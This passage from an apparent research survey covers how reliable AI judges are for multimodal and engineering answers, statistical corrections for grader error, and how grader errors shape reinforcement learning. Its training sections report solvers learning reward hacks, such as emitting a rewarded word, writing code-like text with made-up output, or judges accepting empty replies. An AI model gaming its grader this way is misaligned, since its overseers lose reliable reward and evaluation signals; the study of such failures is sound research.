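Hu and colleagues didn't test what causes the preference. A judge might treat a sketch as evidence that the solver looked closely at the problem, or it might fail to check whether the sketch is accurate. Testing whether adding an irrelevant sketch to a text solution changes the verdict would help separate these explanations. Until someone does this, comparing a solver that draws with one that doesn't will require human checks, at least with most of these judges.

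### Making the judge describe the images first

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, try to improve judges by making them write down what they see before they assess anything. Their reasoning is that a model pays less attention to an image as its own output gets longer, and a judge usually gives its score at the very end. MJ1 therefore works in five stages:

1. It describes the images in the prompt and in each response.
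2. It lists the checkable claims that each response makes.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on set criteria, such as accuracy and completeness.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

In the chart example, the third stage should reject the claim that the bars are 45 and 30, unless the judge itself misread them in the first stage.

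Kumar and colleagues first tried the five stages as a prompt, without training, on Qwen3-VL-30B. On 500 pairs of edited images, accuracy was 62.4% with open-ended reasoning and 66.2% with the five-stage prompt. On 500 reasoning pairs, it rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a gain of only eight or nine pairs that could easily be due to chance.

They then trained the model, first on example judgments and then with reinforcement learning. The reward gave up to 0.2 points for following the format, 1 for choosing the right response and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, a program swapped the two responses and every reference to them in the first three stages, and the model redid the last two stages. The model earned the point if it still preferred the same response. Before this reward, the model had picked the first response about twice as often as the second.

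The consistency test checks whether the verdict follows from the judge's notes, but not whether the notes match the image. Only the reward for the right choice encourages accurate notes, and only on pairs where the image matters. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the reward with coherent notes that ignore the image.

Kumar and colleagues have some evidence that the prompted model used the images. Its accuracy fell to near chance when they gave it a blank square or images from a different pair. This effect is much bigger than the one Zou and colleagues found when they removed the image, but the tasks are different. In half of Kumar and colleagues' pairs, the responses are themselves edited images, so a judge that can't see them has almost no information about them.

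| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, before training | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |

MJ1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by less than a point overall, and that lead comes from the two tasks that involve only generated or edited images. On reasoning, MJ1 trails by 3 points. Still, training raised its reasoning score by 19 points, which is impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. UnifiedReward, an earlier trained judge, beat its base model by only 1.4 points on reasoning pairs without images in the responses.

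It isn't clear how much of MJ1's gain comes from describing the images first. Kumar and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same 70,000 examples without the five stages. The prompt alone had only a small effect, which suggests that most of the gain came from training.

Trained judges also need a check for overlap between training and test data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, a different benchmark, also appear in the training set RLAIF-V. Models trained on that set scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them. On the remaining pairs, they scored no higher than the other models. MJ1's training data include 20,000 examples from RLAIF-V, so its results on VL-RewardBench would need the same check.

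### Hand-drawn answers

Some questions require a student to draw the answer, such as a circuit or a bar chart. *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,015 drawings that 18 people made in response to 300 questions in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts; 470 are correct and 545 contain an error. The judge is given the question, a clean reference diagram and the drawing, and must decide whether the drawing is correct and name any errors.

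GPT-5 was the most accurate of 16 judges, at 78.4%. Three people without special expertise averaged 83.3%, but they graded only 160 of the drawings. That sample is small enough that their average could be off by several points, so the evidence that people grade better than GPT-5 is weaker than the paper suggests. Their average also doesn't show how well a teacher would do.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes:

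| Judge | Accuracy | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy without the reference diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 19.8% | 23.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 66.9% |
| o3 | 74.6% | 32.1% | 19.6% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 68.7% | 55.7% | 10.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 53.7% |
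| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 6.6% | 81.1% | 51.3% |

The two smallest models have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B accepted just one of the 470 correct drawings, while Gemma 3 4B accepted most of the wrong ones. Doubao is also very strict, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fairly lenient.

A judge's strictness also depends on the kind of diagram. GPT-5 rejected 36% of the correct flowcharts and accepted 6% of the wrong ones, but it rejected 6% of the correct charts and accepted 27% of the wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were also much stricter with flowcharts than with charts. If researchers corrected a judge's scores with a single pair of error rates, as Jain and colleagues did for feedback on programs, the corrected scores could be wrong for both kinds of diagram.

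Nearly every judge did better with the reference diagram, which raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by almost 14. The reference helped least on charts, where the question already includes the numbers to plot. GPT-5 gained 4 points on charts, compared with nearly 12 on flowcharts, and o3 did slightly better on charts without the reference.

A reference can also mislead a judge, because a correct drawing may look different from it. A circuit can have another layout, and a geometric construction can follow another method. Su and colleagues counted 93 such drawings among the 470 correct ones. GPT-5 accepted 74% of them, compared with 82% of the drawings that closely matched the reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 60% of the differing drawings and 89% of the close matches. This suggests that the judges partly compare appearances, but the differing drawings may also be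 harder to grade. Su and colleagues don't report how the judges graded the same two groups without the reference, which would help to settle this.

Messy handwriting seems to be a minor problem. GPT-5 was 78.2% accurate when grading drawings made on paper and 79.1% accurate on those made with a stylus or other digital tools. The judges had more trouble interpreting diagrams. They often recognised a wrong chart type or a bad connection in a circuit, but they were worse at identifying errors that depend on the whole drawing, such as a flawed plan for a geometric construction.

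Su and colleagues also tried two longer prompts on three judges. Adding a list of general grading criteria changed accuracy by a point or less in either direction. The criteria covered whether the drawing was complete and its relationships correct, but included nothing specific to the problem. By contrast, Mahdavi and colleagues achieved large gains on olympiad proofs by using a separate rubric for each problem.

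The other prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, lowered all three judges' accuracy by 0.4 to 4.5 points. Su and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning amplifies early misreadings of the drawing. But the printed prompt tells the judge to reason internally and output only the final result. A model that doesn't reason before it answers would have had nowhere to write the steps, so the test doesn't show whether written reasoning helps or hurts.

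### Carrying an early error forward

Engineering problems combine these difficulties, because a solver has to read a technical diagram and then base a long calculation on it. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the diagram shows stops inside a cylinder. The solver overlooked them and treated the whole compression as constant-pressure. But the volume stays constant once the piston reaches the stops, so the later calculations were invalid even where the algebra was right.

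The EngVQA benchmark has 696 problems from five engineering subjects. Its grading method, EngJudge, requires the solver to divide its work into eight labelled stages: the type of problem, the assumptions, the reading of the diagram, the choice of equations, the logic, the algebra, the physical interpretation and the final answer. A judge grades each stage in a separate call, using the reference solution. Each stage starts with 10 points, and the judge deducts 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on severity. Some fundamental mistakes also cap the stage's score.

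The method then lowers the scores of stages that depend on faulty earlier ones:

- adjusted score = stage's own score × average over the stages it depends on of (their adjusted score ÷ 10)

Suppose a stage depends on the assumptions (adjusted score 9) and on the reading of the diagram (adjusted score 3). Even if the stage is faultless, it gets 10 × (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 6. A later stage that depends only on this one can get at most 6. Small errors compound quickly under this rule. If four stages in a row each score 8 on their own, the adjusted scores are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1.

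This is the opposite of the classroom practice of giving full credit for valid work after an early mistake. It also penalises some errors twice. A misread diagram usually makes the final answer wrong, so the solution loses points at the final-answer stage and again when the adjustment is applied.

EngJudge averages the eight adjusted scores and deducts 2 points for each missing stage. Three more calls check the whole solution for incomplete coverage, excessive length and physically impossible results, and each flaw found reduces the score by a percentage. Grading one solution therefore takes 11 calls.

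Wasiq and colleagues compared EngJudge with a single call that scores all eight stages at once, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in both cases. Their results for two solvers make it possible to see where the scores fall:

| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions | Qwen3-VL-8B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One call, plain average of the stages | 8.00 | 5.75 |
| Separate calls, plain average of the stages | 7.19 | 5.18 |
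| Separate calls, early errors carried forward | 5.03 | 3.48 |
| Full EngJudge, with the final deductions | 2.87 | 1.67 |

Wasiq and colleagues attribute the fall from 8.00 to 2.87 to the leniency of a judge that grades everything in one call, but grading the stages separately accounts for only 0.8 of the 5.1 points. The rest comes from carrying errors forward and from the final deductions. Both would lower the scores even if the judge were no better at finding errors, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

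Human scores could show which method is more accurate, but the design of this study makes close agreement with EngJudge almost inevitable. Nine engineering students each saw EngJudge's scores for four problems and rated every score on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high". The researchers converted these ratings into adjustments of between +2 and −2 and added them to EngJudge's score to get the "human" score. The paper reports a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and these human scores, with an average difference of 0.67 points.

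A human score in this study can therefore never be more than 2 points from the automatic one. If the automatic scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, students who chose their ratings at random would still produce a correlation of about 0.9 between the two. The students called the score "about right" in 192 of 393 cases (49%), which is more informative than the correlation. They had also marked each stage as correct or incorrect before seeing EngJudge's evaluation. Comparing those marks with EngJudge's would have been a much better test, but the paper doesn't report the comparison.

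The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3-VL-32B lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's EngJudge score from 2.87 to 0.95. In the single-call version, the same change raises the score from 8.00 to 8.86. Both judges rank Gemini 2.5 Flash above Qwen3-VL-8B under either method, so EngJudge may be useful for comparing solvers and locating their weak stages, but a score means little unless the judge is named.

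### Newer judges

Most of these scores come from older models. The judges in the Multimodal RewardBench 2 and SketchJudge tables all date from 2025 or earlier, and only EngJudge used a model from 2026. GPT-4o's results in particular don't show what current models can do.

They still matter for reading recent papers, because researchers continue to use old judges. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), from November, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers that fixed rules can't match. On a sample of 100, accuracy was 37% by the judge's grades and 39% by human grades. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge is robust, but a judge that rejected 12 right answers and accepted 10 wrong ones would also have produced 37%.

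Recent papers use newer models as judges, but often without human labels to check them. *DRT* (September 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore reasoning about images after Qwen3-235B had graded it. It measured how much the models agreed, which can't reveal mistakes they all make. *Think Before You Score* (September 2026) tests a new trained judge on image generation and editing, but not on reasoning.

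*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) still describes the agreement of multimodal judges as moderate, with the strongest at 62.9% to 72%. That range is below Gemini 3 Pro's average on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so it probably reflects other benchmarks or older judges. The survey also reports that trained reward models drop to near chance on pairs unlike their training data, and that a written log recording success can mislead judges about a video clip of a failure. The second finding is another reason not to rely on logs like those in BrowserArena.

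## What grader errors do to benchmark scores and to training

A benchmark score is usually the share of a solver's answers that the grader accepted. That share includes wrong answers that got through and leaves out right answers that the grader turned away. Let s be the true share of right answers, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts (one minus its false rejection rate), and b its false acceptance rate. Then

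- reported score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a grader accepts 96% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A solver with a true score of 30% gets a reported score of 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.8%. A solver with a true score of 80% gets 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78.8%. The grader raises the weak solver's score by almost six points and lowers the strong solver's by about one, because the weak solver has more wrong answers that the grader might accept. If a is the share of right answers accepted and b is the share of wrong answers accepted, the two kinds of error cancel at a true score of b ÷ (b + 1 − a), which is about 71% here.

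The gap between the two solvers shrinks from 50 points to 43 because the grader's errors multiply every true difference by a − b, which is 0.86 here. This factor, Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a grader with a balanced accuracy of 75% halves every difference between solvers.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

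- true score = (reported score − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the weak solver, (0.358 − 0.10) ÷ 0.86 gives back the true 30%.

The correction assumes that a and b are known and are the same for every solver. In practice, researchers estimate them from a labelled sample. If they estimate b at 5% when it is 10%, the weak solver's corrected score is 34% instead of 30%. Dividing by a − b also magnifies sampling error. With a poor judge whose a − b is only 0.2, a one-point error in the reported score becomes a five-point error in the corrected one.

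Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. Suppose the judge alone grades n answers, and people label another m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones to measure the judge's error rates. With r as the reported score, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

- [r(1 − r) ÷ n + s² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁ + (1 − s)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀] ÷ (a − b)²

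Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human labels. When most of a solver's answers are wrong, the last term usually matters most, so people should label more wrong answers than right ones.

### When error rates differ between solvers

A grader whose error rates differ between solvers can reverse their ranking. Suppose solver A has a true score of 60% and solver B 55%, and the grader accepts 96% of right answers from both. It accepts 5% of A's wrong answers but 25% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more plausible. A would then score 59.6% and B 64.1%. This difference in false acceptance rates is realistic, since Zhou, Xu and colleagues found an even larger one between a weak and a strong solver.

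Correcting both scores with the same error rates can't restore the right order. The correction subtracts b from each score and divides the result by a − b, so the gap grows but the same solver stays ahead. With an average false acceptance rate of 15%, A's corrected score is 55% and B's is 61%. Recovering the true scores, 60% for A and 55% for B, requires separate error rates for each solver.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Adjusting both models' scores using error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened the false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that lay entirely in Qwen's favor.

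Most of the reversal came from false rejections. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes by the judge. It saw each solver's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the true label depended only on whether the final answer was right. Rejecting insufficient reasoning would therefore count as a false rejection whenever the final answer was right.

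### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need a and b. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the remaining answers:

- estimated score = judge's score on unlabelled answers − (judge's score on labelled answers − human score on labelled answers)

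Suppose the judge accepts 35.8% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers from the same solver, it accepts 72 (36.0%) and people accept 61 (30.5%). The judge's acceptance rate is 5.5 points too high on the labelled sample, and subtracting that from 35.8% gives an estimate of 30.3% for the solver's accuracy.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

- estimated score = human score on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

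Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example above, with a true score of 30%, 200 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones:

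| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

Without a judge, people would have to label about 460 answers to match the precision of PPI++. The judge in this example is good, with a balanced accuracy of 93%.

The methods also make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the answers under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the two sets. The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates such a difference, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Researchers can therefore reuse an old labelled set, or one with extra wrong answers, but this is risky when comparing solvers because the judge's error rates may differ from one solver to another.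 Labelling a random sample of each solver's answers avoids the problem and lets researchers use PPI++.

### How many labels the corrections need

Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and the reported score is also 30%, so the corrected score is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the reported score were 50% with the same judge, the corrected score would be 33%, and their variance formula implies that a 10-point interval would need nearly 900 labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

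They also compared the corrected judge with estimating the score directly from the same number of human labels. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be more precise only if that accuracy is at least 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

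Chen and colleagues used much smaller samples to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used human votes on 10% of the pairs, or 41 to 49 votes per comparison, and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. By the standard formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so adding the model verdicts had no visible benefit.

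Fiedler used labels for a third of the questions, about 240 in biology. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.2 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 excluded the true value. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma evidently did better on those than on the rest. In mathematics, where the judge was more accurate, PPI++ estimated a gap of −0.7 points when the true gap was 0.3.

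A few hundred labels per solver can therefore correct a large bias, but they can't separate solvers whose true scores are two or three points apart. Dorner and colleagues (2024) proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the solver, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Random errors in training

When a grader supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its errors affect what the solver learns. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, a right attempt earns on average a − b more than a wrong one. The learning signal therefore shrinks by the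 same factor as a difference between benchmark scores.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the grader in this way, with separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection. They propose two corrections. The first replaces each reward with one that is right on average, which amounts to applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to a single verdict:

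- corrected reward = (reward − b) ÷ (a − b)

The second correction needs only the false rejection rate. A small language model estimates this rate during training by rechecking answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Both corrections did better than uncorrected training, and the second stayed more stable when errors were frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real graders, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

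In theory, random errors should only slow learning as long as a is greater than b. Learning stops when a equals b and reverses when a is smaller, according to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). In the experiments in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026), however, adding random errors to the rewards for school arithmetic reduced accuracy, and the loss persisted even with far more attempts per question. Solvers also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 76% to 72%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

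### Systematic errors in training

A grader's error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the question or the response, such as the format. A solver can learn to produce responses the grader wrongly accepts and avoid those it wrongly rejects, so the grader's error rates change during training. The checker in Xin's audit that accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000 made a systematic error.

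Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that made no mistakes and added one type of error at a time. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps. Before training, the models scored about 21% and 16%.

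| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
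| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even when the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematic false acceptances did far more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

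The two word rules had different effects because each word came with different behaviour. With the polite opening, the models mostly solved the problem normally. With the programming language, they wrote code-like text and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by checking whether, before training, responses containing the word are right more or less often than other attempts at the same question. A word that is common at the start and usually accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse, while one that accompanies right answers leads to a plateau. If a word is rare and accompanies wrong answers, it usually disappears before the model can exploit it.

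A grader's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict how good the trained model will be. In one experiment, halving the range of accepted answers, so that it covered only those above the right one or only those below it, initially reduced the grader's mistakes but produced worse models. The one-sided rule seems to have taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

Much tighter tolerances can also harm training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already get close to the right answer, training collapsed at nearly every tolerance tested. At 0.01%, the tolerance of the checker in Xin's audit, training only reached a plateau.

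These results don't show that random errors are harmless. OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected a random half of its right answers. Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as delaying training without much effect on final performance, and a longer run might have closed that gap, but 500 steps were too few to tell.

Using an accurate grader once every ten steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

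### Rule-based and model-based rewards

Rule-based and model-based graders also make opposite errors during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based graders reject right answers more often as the solver gets stronger. Model-based graders are more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but solvers can learn to produce wrong answers that these graders accept, so the training reward rises without a matching improvement in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite several studies in which model judges accepted replies with no content.

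A hybrid can limit both problems. In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Of about 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right. This is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones, so it isn't the false rejection rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking raised the solver's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The second model can also accept wrong answers, and the study doesn't report how often it does.

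A large improvement in grading accuracy may improve training only slightly. Using xVerify instead of Math-Verify to compute the reward raised the solver's score by only 0.8 points. Rules and models tend to make opposite errors, but there are exceptions. One reward model in the survey accepted just 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39% of right ones.

### A test of leaky rewards in code training

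Egashira and colleagues studied artificial errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested errors already present in a common source of rewards, the tests in MBPP. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks, each with about three tests. A program earns the reward if it passes them, and wrong programs sometimes pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

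Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests in one set of five runs and the additional tests in another. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and a maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points, and used the additional tests for the final scores of both sets.

The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no measured effect on ability. On new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75. That bound is well below the registered limit, but a loss of 0.75 points would still be a substantial part of the total improvement from training, which was only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks.

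About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang's audit found that 47.57% of these failures came from wrong programs. Many of the others came from defects in the additional tests, such as invalid inputs or checks that rejected correct code. Some of the 8.37-point difference therefore comes from the stricter tests rejecting correct programs.

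The models didn't exploit these errors, probably because there was no general trick to learn. A wrong program that passes one task's weak tests is of little use on another, whereas a word that always earns a reward works on every question. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests didn't grow during training. Zhang again found no growth in longer, 800-step runs with two other small models, though the test was too weak to rule out a modest increase in one of them. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models would find something to exploit.

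Researchers can find most of this leakage before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the leakage.
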